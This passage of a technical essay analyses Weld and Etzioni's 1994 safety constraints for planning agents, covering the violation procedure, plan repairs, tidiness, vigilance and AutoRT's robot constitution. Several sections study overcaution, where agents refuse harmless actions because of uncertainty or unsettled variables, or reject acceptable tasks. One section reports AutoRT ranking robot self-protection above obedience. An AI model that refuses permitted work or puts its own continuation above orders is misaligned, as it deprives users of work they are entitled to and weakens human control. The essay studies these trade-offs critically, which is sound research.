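The mistake does not affect the consistency argument, since a constraint that forbids nothing can't conflict with anything. But it matters to anyone who writes constraints, because joining two conditions with "and" gives less protection than listing them separately. Suppose a designer writes the condition "f is on disk and f is read-protected". A file that is on disk but readable fails this condition at the start, so the constraint does not cover it and the agent may delete it. Two separate constraints would have kept the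 file on disk. Weld and Etzioni's claim would be correct if the definition treated each half of an "and" as its own constraint, but it treats the two halves as one condition.

### Hands-off goals

The "hands-off" label on Rodney's goals came from UWL, a planning language that Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) presented in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*. UWL's successor, SADL, kept the label, and the planner PUCCINI used SADL to run the Internet Softbot. Keith Golden's *Leap Before You Look* (1998) describes hands-off as a goal that prohibits the agent from changing the fact in question. By that description, it is stricter than dont-disturb, which forbids change in only one direction. Under dont-disturb, the agent may protect a readable file but not make a protected file readable. A hands-off goal on read protection would forbid both changes, as does the pair of dont-disturb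 constraints on P and ¬P.

A hands-off goal also covers a single fact, so a goal that protected the files of Rodney's users would forbid deleting a file even after it was backed up. With dont-disturb, a designer can protect the condition that a file is "on tape or on disk", which lets the agent delete files it has archived. The constraint also applies to every order the user gives, not just to one goal. For a user who wants one file left alone during one task, hands-off is simpler and perhaps safer, since there is less to get wrong. But hands-off is a poor basis for a general account of harm, because useful work nearly always changes something.

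### What the definition leaves out

A plan either satisfies a dont-disturb constraint or violates it, even though harm comes in degrees. Deleting one unarchived file violates the constraint just as deleting ten thousand does. The agent never has to compare the two because it can always do nothing. This matters when a small harm would prevent a large loss. For instance, deleting one worthless unarchived file might free enough space for somebody to save a week of results. The agent must still refuse to delete the file, and the definition does not account for the results lost by refusing.

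Weld and Etzioni's definition also leaves out probability. Each wⱼ follows with certainty from the action before it, so the definition doesn't cover a command that corrupts a file once in a million runs. Forbidding every action with any chance of harm would rule out nearly everything a real computer does, but forbidding only actions certain to cause harm would permit reckless ones. A designer has to choose an acceptable level of risk between these extremes, and the definition gives no way to express it.

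The dont-disturb constraint also makes no exception for consent. If the owner of `paper.tex` wants every copy deleted, including the one on tape, the constraint still forbids it, because dont-disturb overrides direct orders. A designer could extend the condition to "f is on tape, or f is on disk, or the owner has agreed to lose f". But a planner may then try to bring about the owner's agreement, perhaps by pestering her or changing the record of her consent. Bringing about a backup is fine, because the copy removes the danger. Rodney's "find-out" goals, which required it to learn a fact without changing it, would suit consent better, but dont-disturb has no equivalent.

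Finally, the definition does not mention people. Asimov's First Law protects human beings, whereas dont-disturb protects the truth of sentences, and only the intentions of whoever wrote the sentences link the two. The tape constraint gives a student's only draft and a forgotten log file the same protection. An oil slick breaks a "clear highway" constraint whether the road is busy or closed for the night. The definition also does not count an injury to a person as harm unless it violates a listed condition.

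## How does the planner avoid breaking a constraint, and at what cost?

The planner enforces the designer's constraints by testing each new action before adding it to the plan. If an effect of the action could break a constraint, the planner must repair the plan or leave the action out. Weld and Etzioni could reuse UCPOP's threat handling, so the main new code is a short procedure called `violation`.

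### The violation procedure

`violation(E, C)` takes an effect E and a constraint C, and returns the conditions under which E breaks C. The effect is a list of literals, which are simple facts or their negations. The constraint must be in conjunctive normal form, which means clauses joined by "and", each made of literals joined by "or". The tape constraint has one clause with two literals, "f is on tape or f is a file on the disk".

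The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list, R.
2. Take the clauses of C one at a time.
3. For each clause, take the literals of E one at a time.
4. If a literal of E contradicts a literal in the clause, add to R the condition that all the other literals in that clause are false.
5. Return R. The effect breaks the constraint if any condition in R holds.

If the constraint is P ∨ Q and an action makes P false, only Q can keep the clause true, so the procedure returns ¬Q. If the constraint is just P, the same action always breaks it, so the procedure returns True. If the action affects neither P nor Q, R stays empty, which counts as False and means there is no conflict.

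The conditions in R refer to the state after the action, which matters when an action has several effects. For example, a single archive command might write a file to tape and remove it from the disk. Removing the file contradicts "f is a file", so the procedure returns "f is not on tape". But f is on tape after this command, so the command does not break the constraint.

### Four ways to repair a plan

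Suppose a softbot has to bring a disk that is 94 per cent full below 90 per cent. `thesis.tex` and `paper.tex` each take up 3 per cent of the disk, so the softbot has to remove both, but only `thesis.tex` has a tape copy. When the planner considers `rm paper.tex`, `violation` returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape". Whenever `violation` returns anything other than False, the planner has to use one of four repairs, which Weld and Etzioni call disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

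To disavow an effect, the planner checks whether the effect was already true at the start. The effect of `rm paper.tex` is that `paper.tex` is not a file, but it was a file at the start, so disavowal fails. Disavowal would work for a scratch file that the softbot creates during the job and then deletes, because that file did not exist at the start.

Confrontation applies to conditional effects. The effect of `rm` is unconditional, but the planner could free the same amount of space by moving `paper.tex` to a second disk. Suppose the second disk holds a different document, also called `paper.tex`, with no tape copy. A move, like a copy, destroys an older file only if that file already has the target name, so this effect is conditional. The planner confronts it by adding a subgoal that no other file has the name when the move happens, which it can achieve by renaming the older document first.

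This example works only if the action descriptions distinguish files from their names, as Rodney's did. Otherwise, there is a file called `paper.tex` on the second disk both before and after the move, so the planner detects no violation.

Penberthy and Weld had already used the same repair in UCPOP to protect goals. In their example, a dictionary has to go to the office in a briefcase while a paycheck stays at home. The paycheck starts in the briefcase, and moving the briefcase moves everything inside it. UCPOP adds a subgoal that the paycheck not be in the briefcase, so the plan includes taking it out before the trip.

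Evasion uses the alternatives that the constraint allows. Deleting `paper.tex` is acceptable if the file is on tape afterwards. Through a step called goal regression, the planner works out what must be true before the deletion for the file to be on tape after it. Since `rm` doesn't affect the tape, the file must already be there. The planner makes this a subgoal and adds a command to copy the file to tape before the deletion.

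The planner also has to repair `rm thesis.tex`, because `violation` uses only the effect and the constraint, not what is on the tape. `violation` returns "`thesis.tex` is not on tape", so evasion creates the subgoal that the file is on tape. The start state already satisfies this subgoal, so the planner adds no action. It records a link from the start state to the deletion, which protects the tape copy until the deletion.

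These links matter if the tape has room for only one file, so that copying `paper.tex` overwrites the copy of `thesis.tex`. The planner tests the copy command like any other action, and evasion requires `thesis.tex` to be on the disk when the overwriting happens. The deletion of `thesis.tex` must therefore come after the copy command. But it must also come before that command, while the old copy is still on the tape. No order satisfies both requirements, so the planner's ordinary method for handling threats forces it to abandon this plan.

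If there is no tape, the planner cannot achieve the subgoal that evasion creates. It then refuses `rm paper.tex` and backtracks to look for another way to free the space, such as using the second disk. Because refusal applies to a single action, the agent fails to carry out the user's order only if the planner finds no other acceptable plan.

### Where the test and the definition differ

The procedure is stricter than the definition of dont-disturb when a constraint contains "and". Under the definition, the condition "f is on disk and f is read-protected" doesn't protect a file that is on disk but readable. But the procedure tests each clause separately. Deleting the file contradicts the clause "f is on disk", which has no other literals, so `violation` returns True. The planner can't disavow, confront or evade the effect, so it refuses the deletion.

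This also explains Weld and Etzioni's claim that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) prevents any change to P. The claim is wrong for their definition but right for their algorithm, because making P false contradicts one clause and making it true contradicts the other.

Disavowal errs in the other direction and can let through a plan that destroys a file. Suppose the tape is blank at the start, and the user asks the softbot to remove `paper.tex` from the disk and leave the tape blank. The planner can produce this plan:

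1. Copy `paper.tex` to tape.
2. Delete `paper.tex`.
3. Erase the tape.

The deletion passes because the file is on tape at that moment. The erasure then makes "`paper.tex` is on tape" false, which `violation` marks as harmful if the file is not on the disk. But `paper.tex` was not on tape at the start either, so the effect was already true then and the planner may disavow it. The plan passes every test but leaves no copy of the paper. This breaks the definition, because the condition held at the start (the file was on disk) and is false at the end. The case follows from Weld and Etzioni's wording of the repair, but they do not discuss it.

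To fix this, the planner should disavow an effect only if the whole clause was false for that file at the start. For `paper.tex` the clause was true, so the planner would have to evade the erasure by putting the file back on disk, or refuse it. Weld and Etzioni use nearly this test elsewhere in the paper to explain how an agent decides what to clean up under restore. The original and corrected tests give the same result for constraints with only one literal, which may be why the gap is easy to miss.

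### Unsettled variables

UCPOP often adds an action before choosing what the action applies to. It might add `rm ?x`, where ?x stands for a file it will choose later. This reduces search because the planner doesn't have to try every file separately. But the planner tests an action against the constraints when it adds the action, so it has to account for the possible values of ?x.

Suppose a constraint forbids deleting `paper.tex` under any circumstances and protects no other file. A test that checks only whether the effect of `rm ?x` could match the constraint returns True, because ?x could be `paper.tex`. The planner then rejects `rm ?x` altogether, although deleting `thesis.tex` would have been harmless. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this overcaution in a footnote. The agent stays safe, but the planner may lose completeness, meaning it can miss a plan that would have worked.

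Variables that mean "every", as in `rm *`, cause no such trouble, because they leave no choice undecided.

An exact `violation` would also have to return the condition "?x is `paper.tex`". The number of possible combinations multiplies with each undecided variable, so three variables that could each stand for any of 100 files give a million combinations. Weld and Etzioni believed that restoring completeness would make the procedure take exponential time in the worst case, though they gave no proof.

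UCPOP could already handle simple cases. When an action with an undecided variable threatens a goal, UCPOP can add a restriction such as "?x is not `paper.tex`" and leave the rest of the choice open. Weld and Etzioni did not include this among their four repairs. Adding it would preserve the plan to delete `thesis.tex`, but it would also give the planner one more option to consider.

### The cost of a test

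Each call to `violation` takes O(ec) time, meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to the number of literals in the effect (e) times the number in the constraint (c). Deleting a file has one effect literal and the tape constraint has two, so the procedure makes two comparisons. Checking an action with three effect literals against a constraint with four takes twelve comparisons. Checking it against twenty such constraints takes 240, which is trivial even for a computer from 1994.

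The value of c depends on how the designer phrases the constraint, because Weld and Etzioni count literals after conversion to conjunctive normal form. The condition "f is on tape and verified, or f is on disk and readable" has four literals, but the converted version has four clauses and eight literals. If a designer joins ten such pairs with "or", conversion produces 1,024 clauses of ten literals each. Few people would write a constraint like that, so this is a limit on the language more than a practical problem.

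If the test finds a possible conflict, the planner also has to pay for a repair:

| Repair | When it can work | What it adds to the plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Nothing | Linear in the size of the start state |
| Confront | The effect is conditional | A subgoal that the effect's trigger is false | Linear in the size of the trigger |
| Evade | Another literal can keep the clause true | A subgoal that it does so | The time needed for goal regression |
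| Refuse | Always | Nothing | Constant |

These figures cover only the work of setting up a repair. Evasion takes little work to set up because the planner just adds "`paper.tex` is on tape" as a subgoal. The planner must then search for a way to get the file onto tape, or find that there is none, and that can take far longer.

### The cost of the search

Before it finds a complete plan, a planner with b options at each choice and n choices to make may have to examine about bⁿ partial plans. Checking each new action against the constraints adds a modest amount of work, but the constraints can also change b and n, and those changes affect the total much more.

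Refusal removes options, which can speed up planning. Three options at each of twelve choices give 531,441 combinations. If the constraints cut the options to two, only 4,096 remain. But if the shortest safe plan takes twenty choices, two options at each give over a million. Confrontation and evasion don't reduce the number of options, and each can add subgoals that require further choices. So Weld and Etzioni make no general prediction about whether constraints speed up planning or slow it down.

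They also warn that the planner might fail to halt. In the example of the softbot without a tape, a planner without the constraint would find the two deletions and stop. With the constraint, there may be no acceptable plan, and a planner like UCPOP can't always establish that. For instance, to get a file uncompressed, it can add an `uncompress` command, which requires the file to be compressed. To achieve that, it can add a `compress` command, which requires the file to be uncompressed, and so on. Because there is always a longer partial plan to try, the planner can keep searching without freeing the disk space or reporting that the order is impossible.

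UCPOP's completeness doesn't prevent this, because it covers only problems that have a solution. It also doesn't automatically extend to a planner with the new repairs. Evasion can create a subgoal with alternatives, such as "the file is on tape or on the second disk", but Penberthy and Weld's proofs exclude preconditions that contain "or". Their program could already handle such preconditions, so the gap may be only in the proofs.

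An engineer can avoid endless search by switching to a planner that records every state it has visited. A world described by a finite list of facts has a finite number of states, so this planner must eventually stop. That may still take a very long time, because each additional fact doubles the number of possible states.

A different planner doesn't necessarily need the `violation` procedure either. Weld and Etzioni observe that safe planning can be expressed as a standard planning problem, for example by adding the constraint to each action's preconditions. For the tape constraint, `rm f` would gain the precondition "f is on tape, or f was neither on tape nor on disk at the start". Any planner that can handle such preconditions and has a record of the start state would then avoid the forbidden deletions. This suggests that safe planning is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning,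 which is already hard.

Later planners made ordinary planning much faster. *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (Weld, 1999) reported that Graphplan was often orders of magnitude faster than UCPOP. An engineer who built the 1994 constraints into such a planner could expect some of that speedup, but the worst case would still be exponential.

### Is the method tractable?

Weld and Etzioni showed that a planner can detect a possible violation in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They did not show that it can find a safe plan that quickly. Penberthy and Weld called UCPOP "clearly exponential", and adding constraints does not change that.

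The narrower result is still useful to a designer who has already accepted the computation a planner requires, because the test adds little work per action. But the test is fast only because the action descriptions list every effect, so the planner only has to match effects against the constraint. Pollock argued in *Goal Regression* that UCPOP's way of stopping parts of a plan from interfering with one another requires threats to be computable, and that they may not be for an autonomous agent in a complex environment. The same objection applies to `violation`. If an agent has to reason out whether a command will destroy a file, that reasoning could easily take more computation than the test.

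Weld and Etzioni reported no run times, so the constraints' practical effect on planning time remained unknown. Penberthy and Weld had published run times for UCPOP two years earlier. On an IBM workstation, it solved six small problems in 0.51 to 2.41 seconds each, considering 11 to 24 partial plans per problem. Running the same kind of problem with and without constraints would have shown how often they shorten or lengthen the search. The most informative cases would have been those with no safe plan, where the planner could run forever according to the worst-case analysis.

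## What happens when an order and a constraint conflict?

Weld and Etzioni use a fixed ranking in which dont-disturb constraints come first, then the user's order, then restore constraints. A softbot should therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it has to delete valuable LaTeX files to do so, but it should print an old letter even if it has to leave a mail file uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni intended the `restore` constraint to deal with untidiness, such as leaving a phone off the hook, a drawer open or kitchen utensils out of place. They call an agent tidy if it guarantees that it will respect every `restore` constraint.

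### The definition of restore

The notation is the same as for dont-disturb, with G standing for the goal the user ordered. A plan of n actions satisfies restore(C) if:

> for every substitution θ, if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

This differs from dont-disturb in two ways. The condition has to hold only in wₙ, the state after the last action, so the agent may break it along the way. It also makes an exception for changes the order requires. If the user says "uncompress `old-mail`", the goal entails that `old-mail` is not compressed, so the agent can leave it uncompressed and still count as tidy.

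The reference state is again the state when the order arrives, so restore(compressed(f)) doesn't require the agent to compress files that someone else left uncompressed yesterday.

### Planning first, cleaning up afterwards

Weld and Etzioni's planner works in two phases. It first looks for a safe plan that carries out the order, ignoring tidiness. It then uses the `violation` procedure again to check each effect in that plan against the restore constraints. If an effect would break a condition that held at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal.

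Suppose the user in the earlier example asks only for a printout of the compressed mail file and never mentions compression. Phase one produces `uncompress` followed by `print`. In phase two, `violation` detects that uncompressing the file breaks the constraint, so the planner adds the clean-up goal itself and places a `compress` action after `print`. If the plan uncompressed a directory of forty files, twenty-five of which were compressed at the start, the planner would add twenty-five clean-up goals and leave the other fifteen files alone.

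Cleaning can make a new mess, so the planner also checks the actions it adds in phase two. Wiping a countertop, for example, can drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can then add a step to sweep the floor, or have the robot catch the crumbs as they fall.

If the planner runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next one so that, as the ranking requires, the failed clean-up doesn't block the order. But the planner may instead search forever for a clean-up that doesn't exist. This is less serious than the same problem with dont-disturb, because by phase two the planner already has a safe plan that carries out the order. An engineer could set a time limit and run whatever plan is ready when it expires.

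Dropping goals one at a time can also leave the most important goal unmet. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses and can clean only three squares. Under the 1994 method, the truck would clean the first three squares on the list, even if the fourth mattered most.

### Messes that phase two cannot undo

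Weld and Etzioni admit that their method can fail to find a tidy plan when one exists. Suppose a kitchen robot can open a jar by unscrewing the lid or by smashing the glass, and a restore constraint requires it to repair any jar it breaks. Phase one ignores this constraint, so it may choose smashing. No action mends glass, so phase two drops the clean-up goal, and the robot breaks a jar it could have opened by unscrewing the lid. The planner could revisit its phase-one choices whenever a clean-up goal fails, but it might have to search every possible way of carrying out the order.

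Weld and Etzioni expected such failures to be rare, and said they had not met one in the cases they investigated, such as searching old mail files for a message and recompressing them afterwards. One reason is that most actions in a kitchen or a file system are reversible. People also arrange their surroundings to make cleaning easy, for instance by installing dishwashers or writing commands that have inverses.

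Their other reason is a conjecture that most clean-up goals are "trivially serializable", which means that the planner can achieve them in any order without undoing earlier progress. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two goals trivially serializable if the planner can extend any partial plan it builds for either goal into a plan for both. If actions are reversible and the conjecture holds, tidiness adds work only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals.

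There is little evidence for all this. Weld and Etzioni did not say how many cases they had investigated, and nobody had yet built the mechanism into the Internet Softbot, which could send e-mail, an action that is hard to undo.

Etzioni and Weld mention that the softbot's planner accepted rules telling it to prefer some options to others, and these offered an easy partial remedy. A rule to prefer unscrewing the jar to smashing it would usually save the jar, but could not guarantee its safety. Protecting the jar with dont-disturb would guarantee its safety, but the robot would then have to refuse the order if smashing the jar were the only way to open it. So for irreversible damage, the 1994 method has no dependable way to tell a robot to avoid the damage if it can but cause it if it must.

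### A gap in the definition

The definition of restore also gives the wrong result in a case that Weld and Etzioni used to introduce it. They considered an order that the agent can carry out only by leaving a file uncompressed, and decided that the order should take priority. Suppose the order is to print `old-mail` on a system with no `compress` command. Every plan that prints the file leaves it uncompressed, but the goal is only that the file is printed, which doesn't entail that it is uncompressed. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and every plan that obeys the order violates the constraint. This result comes from checking the definition against the paper's own example, not from published criticism.

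The exception is narrow because the agent's model contains no general laws. Only the descriptions of individual actions connect printing with compression, so the goal entails a mess only if it explicitly includes one. The algorithm still drops the clean-up goal and prints the file, as Weld and Etzioni wanted, and the definition fails only as a test of whether the agent is tidy.

One possible fix would excuse any condition that no safe plan for the order could restore. That works for the mail file but not for the leaking truck. If the truck has to cross ten squares and can clean any one of them but not all ten, the fix excuses none of them, because each could be cleaned under some plan. A better definition would compare whole plans, and accept a safe plan unless another safe plan for the order restores all the same conditions and at least one more. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini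 and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of minimal sacrifice for values that an agent can't satisfy together.

Klassen and colleagues instead have their planner look for a plan that leaves the fewest facts changed, not counting facts that the goal specifies. After the plan reaches its goal, a bookkeeping step for each fact adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed, and a standard planner minimises the total. Because this method handles the order and the mess together, an unavoidable mess doesn't rule out a plan, and the planner would unscrew the jar.

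They tried this on ten small problems. Even the best plans changed between 1 and 13 facts, so none of the orders could be carried out without side effects. The count covers every fact in the model, including many a user would never list in a constraint, but it suggests unavoidable changes are common. The method is also slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning for the fewest changes took 6 to 20 seconds. Tripling the number of objects in one problem, with the task unchanged, raised the time from 7 seconds to nearly three minutes.

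### Using up resources

Restore can't cover things that an agent has to use up. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," Weld and Etzioni wrote, and the question is how many. They regarded waste as harm, so they proposed another constraint, min-consume, for designers to attach to a valuable resource. A thrifty agent carries out its orders using as little of that resource as possible.

Min-consume brings back the optimisation that Weld and Etzioni had hoped to avoid when they rejected utility functions. A planner can check dont-disturb or restore by looking at one plan. But a plan that makes the omelet with three eggs violates min-consume only if another plan uses fewer, and the planner may have to examine every plan to find out. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and hoped existing research on resource management in planning would help.

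A limit is easier to check than a minimum, because the planner can test "at most three eggs" on one plan at a time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) later listed a similar option, giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact on its environment. Choosing the limit is difficult, because one egg may make the omelet impossible and twelve allows a lot of waste. The planner could try one egg, then two, and so on, but before moving on it would have to establish that no one-egg plan exists, which can again mean searching through every possible plan.

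When plans use several resources, there may be no single thriftiest one. The plan that uses the fewest eggs may use the most gas, and someone then has to decide how to weigh eggs against gas. Weld and Etzioni also didn't say whether thrift ranks above tidiness, although the two conflict whenever cleaning uses hot water.

### What a fixed ranking cannot express

Dont-disturb makes no distinction between degrees of harm, and the ranking doesn't account for how urgent an order is. Suppose a dont-disturb constraint protects the grass beside a road, and someone orders the pothole robot to move its steamroller out of the way of an ambulance. If the only route crosses the grass, the robot must refuse. The designer could protect the grass with restore instead, but then even a trivial order would outrank the constraint.

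Weights can express the cases in between. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 points for breaking a dont-disturb constraint, 1,000 for failing to carry out an order, and 1 for leaving a condition unrestored. An agent that minimises its points will follow the 1994 ranking as long as there are fewer than 1,000 conditions to restore. If the designer reduces the penalty for damaging the grass to 500, the robot will cross it for the ambulance. If the penalty for refusing a trivial order is only 100, the robot will still keep off the grass when given one. A fixed ranking is therefore a special case of weighting, in which the penalty at each level exceeds the total of all penalties at the levels below.

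### Fixed priorities or weighed costs?

The best argument for fixed priorities is that weights are hard to choose. A designer can be sure that irreplaceable files matter more than disk space without knowing by how much, and a badly chosen weight could lead the agent to delete them. Rankings also make decisions easier to explain because, as Grandi and colleagues point out, a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. Comparing two plans is fast, but finding the best plan is, in the worst case, about as hard as classical planning.

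Hard constraints are still used. PDDL3, a version of the standard language for planning problems, allows both constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, and preferences, which a plan may break. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot task planning, uses hard constraints for safety, such as a rule that nothing may ever be placed on a fragile block.

A ranking can also allow for urgency. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its highest value is avoiding danger, and its second is avoiding annoying people. Normally the delivery ranks below both, so the robot asks. When the delivery is urgent, it ranks above avoiding annoyance but still below avoiding danger, so the robot sounds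 the horn unless it is near the theatre.

Weld and Etzioni always rank the order above tidiness, which is like applying the urgent setting to every order. If the order's rank could vary, a user could put tidiness first when a job can wait. This wouldn't help the ambulance as long as protecting the grass shares the top rank with avoiding real dangers. Grandi and colleagues also acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy by degrees.

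Weighing a constraint against other goals makes most sense for tidiness, where a badly chosen weight may only leave a drawer open. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a robot that fetches a beer from a fridge. A language model suggests closing the fridge afterwards, which nobody ordered and which adds an eighth step to a seven-step plan. A designer can make this a required subgoal or a soft goal, which is optional but earns a small reward. With the reward, the planner included this step, but it will do so only if the reward is worth more than the extra step.

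The Internet Softbot already made some trade-offs of this kind. Etzioni and Weld had it ask the user for more information if the user told it to send a memo to "Mitchell" and finding the right Mitchell would take a lot of searching.

Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic techniques. The fridge example suggests that it can when there are only a few soft goals. Klassen and colleagues' timings show how quickly computing time rises when every fact counts. A sensible design would keep absolute bans for the few conditions that nobody should trade away and assign penalties for violating a short list of others.

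Even a short list of bans will sometimes block an order that a person would want carried out. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) treats reaching the goal and obeying the law as separate properties of a plan, so a planner can also reason about plans that do neither. Such a planner could show the road crew a plan that gets the steamroller out of the ambulance's way by crossing the grass, and identify the ban this breaks. The crew could then decide whether to lift the ban.

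## Must the agent prevent harm, and when does caution stop it acting?

The 1994 constraints cover only harm that the agent itself causes. A pothole robot that refuses to drive its steamroller across protected grass therefore breaks none of them, even if the refusal makes an ambulance late. The same refusal could breach Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

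"Inaction" can mean two failures. An agent may let someone come to harm that it could have prevented. Or it may leave useful work undone because the work might do harm, a failure known here as conservative inaction. A duty to prevent harm gives the agent more reasons to act, while a ban on causing harm gives it more reasons not to. A badly designed softbot could fail both ways, refusing a harmless order but letting a user wipe his own disk.

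### Vigilance

Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevented a human from harming herself. They pointed out that many computers already had a primitive form of vigilance, a prompt to confirm that you really want to delete all your files. A user could still delete them by confirming the command.

For a fuller version, they suggested giving dont-disturb and restore an extra argument that names whose actions the agent must police:

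- With `self`, the agent restricts only its own actions, as before.
- With `Sam`, it cleans up after Sam and tries to prevent him from violating safety constraints.
- With `everyone`, it does the same for all other agents as well.

A designer could define other classes, such as new users. If the tape constraint applied to Sam, the softbot would have to step in when he was about to delete a file with no backup, perhaps by copying it to tape first.

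Weld and Etzioni gave no formal definition of this version, and their existing definition does not apply to it. That definition tests the actions in the agent's own plan, and classical planning assumes that nobody else changes the world. Sam therefore never does anything in the model, so the agent can satisfy any constraint on him by ignoring him. A designer would first have to add a model of what Sam might do.

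If the agent had to prevent harm, the empty plan would no longer be safe. If Sam is typing a command that deletes his only draft, an agent that does nothing lets the violation happen. Constraints could also conflict, for instance if Sam and a colleague were each about to delete a file and the agent had time to back up only one. Weld and Etzioni asked only that the agent "attempt" to prevent violations. That avoids the contradiction but leaves no test of whether the agent tried hard enough.

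Even so, vigilance is narrower than Asimov's inaction clause, because it covers only harm that people do. The clause covers harm from any source, including a falling tree or a failing disk.

### Three objections to vigilance

Weld and Etzioni thought their own suggestion was problematic because the agent has no representation of other people's goals, so its help may get in their way. Suppose Sam uncompresses an old mail file to read it. The softbot is supposed to compress the file again when Sam has finished, but it can't tell whether he has finished or gone to lunch. It can tell when its own plans are finished because it knows their goals and last steps. Timing matters less for deletions, which do their damage at once, but Sam may still have a good reason to delete something.

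They also conjectured, without user tests, that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. This is plausible, because if one deletion in 500 is a mistake, a softbot that questions every deletion interrupts the user needlessly 499 times for each file it might save. By then the user may well be confirming deletions without reading the message.

The most serious objection is that an agent that can observe only part of a complex world might reject useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. The fixed ranking makes this worse because dont-disturb outranks the user's order. If vigilance keeps that rank, the softbot has to look for danger before it does the job, and it can never establish that none remains. A better interface would not help. A designer could rank vigilance below orders, or limit it to dangers the agent happens to notice while working, but the agent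 would then miss some harm it could have prevented.

### Refusal as the safe default

Without vigilance (a duty to prevent harm), an agent breaks no constraint by following the empty plan, which is to do nothing, so it can always stay safe by refusing an order. If an engineer adds a time limit to stop endless searches, the agent also refuses when it runs out of time.

With complete information, the planner mostly refuses actions that really would break a constraint. An agent that lacks information may also refuse harmless ones.

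### A protected fact whose truth is unknown

Suppose dont-disturb(read-protected(f)) covers Gore's files, and a user orders the softbot to make `letter.txt` readable by everyone. The softbot doesn't know whether the letter is currently read-protected. The 1994 definition and the 1994 planner give different results here. The derivation below, which applies each of them to this case, does not come from any published source.

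1. The definition protects the letter only if the start description w₀ entails that it is read-protected. Here w₀ leaves the matter open, so it does not entail this.
2. The definition therefore gives the letter no protection, and the plan satisfies the constraint.
3. The planner compares the command's effect, "`letter.txt` is not read-protected", with the constraint. They contradict each other and the constraint has no other literal, so `violation` returns True.
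4. The planner can't disavow the effect, because it can't establish that the letter was readable at the start. It can't confront an unconditional effect, and the constraint offers no alternative that would let it evade. It refuses.

Each answer is wrong in one of the two possible situations:

| Actual state of the letter | Correct answer with full information | Definition, state unknown | Planner, state unknown |
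|---|---|---|---|
| Read-protected | Forbid the command | Permits it, exposing the letter | Refuses |
| Already readable | Allow the command | Permits it | Refuses needlessly |

The planner's answer also depends on how it represents unknown facts. Many classical planners treat any fact missing from the start description as false. Such a planner would assume the letter was already readable, disavow the effect and perhaps expose a private letter.

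A designer could repair the definition by testing the plan against every start state compatible with what the agent knows. In one of those states the letter is protected, so the command fails the test. The definition and the planner would then agree, but the agent would refuse anything it was unsure about. If an order covers 200 files and the softbot is unsure about one, it can't carry out the order in full, even if that file has been readable for years.

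The softbot can sometimes act without knowing a relevant fact. Suppose it knows that `paper.tex` is on disk but not whether it is on tape. The tape condition holds at the start because of the disk copy. After a deletion, the softbot would no longer know that any copy existed, so the definition forbids deleting the file straight away. The planner can avoid this problem by making a new tape copy first, which at worst is an unnecessary backup.

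### Looking first, or asking

The softbot can often get the information it lacks. For Gore's letter, one `ls` command with the right option shows the file's permissions. If the letter is readable, the planner can disavow the effect and go ahead. If it is protected, the planner has good reason to refuse.

Checking one fact takes little effort, but the effort grows when a plan depends on many unknown facts. An agent that plans in advance for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts must consider 1,024 cases. It could check all ten before planning, but it may be unable to check some until the work is under way, and another user could protect the letter between the check and the command. Checking can also do harm, as when an agent opens a letter to find out whether it is private.

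This kind of search at least ends, because the softbot needs to check only the facts that its own planned actions threaten, and the `violation` procedure identifies those. A vigilant agent has no such list of facts to check, since danger could come from any user or file.

The agent can ask a person about things that no command reveals, such as whether Gore minds. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on the stakes. Suppose one such letter in ten is private, exposing a private letter causes trouble equivalent to 100 lost minutes, and a needless refusal wastes five minutes. Going ahead without asking then loses ten minutes on average, and always refusing loses four and a half. Asking is better than either if the question takes one minute, but worse than refusing if it takes six. This calculation uses probabilities and weights, which the 1994 constraints were designed to avoid.

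### AutoRT drops the inaction clause

Language models made it possible to give a robot rules in ordinary English. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, described a Google DeepMind system in which such models proposed and vetted tasks for a fleet of robots in offices and kitchens. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings. The models worked from a "robot constitution", a list of written rules that began with three adapted from Asimov:

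- A robot may not injure a human being.
- It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the rule against injury.
- It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with either of the other rules.

Further rules barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and anything heavier than a book.

Ahn and colleagues put self-protection above obedience because people might ask for tasks that endangered the robots. They removed the words "through inaction" because the robot's agency was limited and because, they wrote, "we do not want to bias towards in-action". Asimov's clause demands action, but it might still have caused inaction if a language model vetting tasks treated it as another ground for rejecting them, or put off its work to look for danger, as Weld and Etzioni had feared. Ahn and colleagues did not report testing this. The deletion also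 avoided a contradiction, because a robot that may not attempt tasks involving humans could hardly rescue one. Human supervisors kept that responsibility, and at least one had to have the robots in sight unless barriers enclosed the workspace.

The system was still cautious in choosing tasks. Ahn and colleagues considered it better to reject too many than too few. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, they judged 228 safe and feasible and 31 unsuitable. The language model that filtered the proposals rejected 17 of the unsuitable tasks and let 14 through, which human operators then caught. The published totals imply that it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were mistakes. Such mistakes hardly mattered for a robot collecting practice data, which could try something else, but they would matter much more to a person waiting for the robot to carry out an order.

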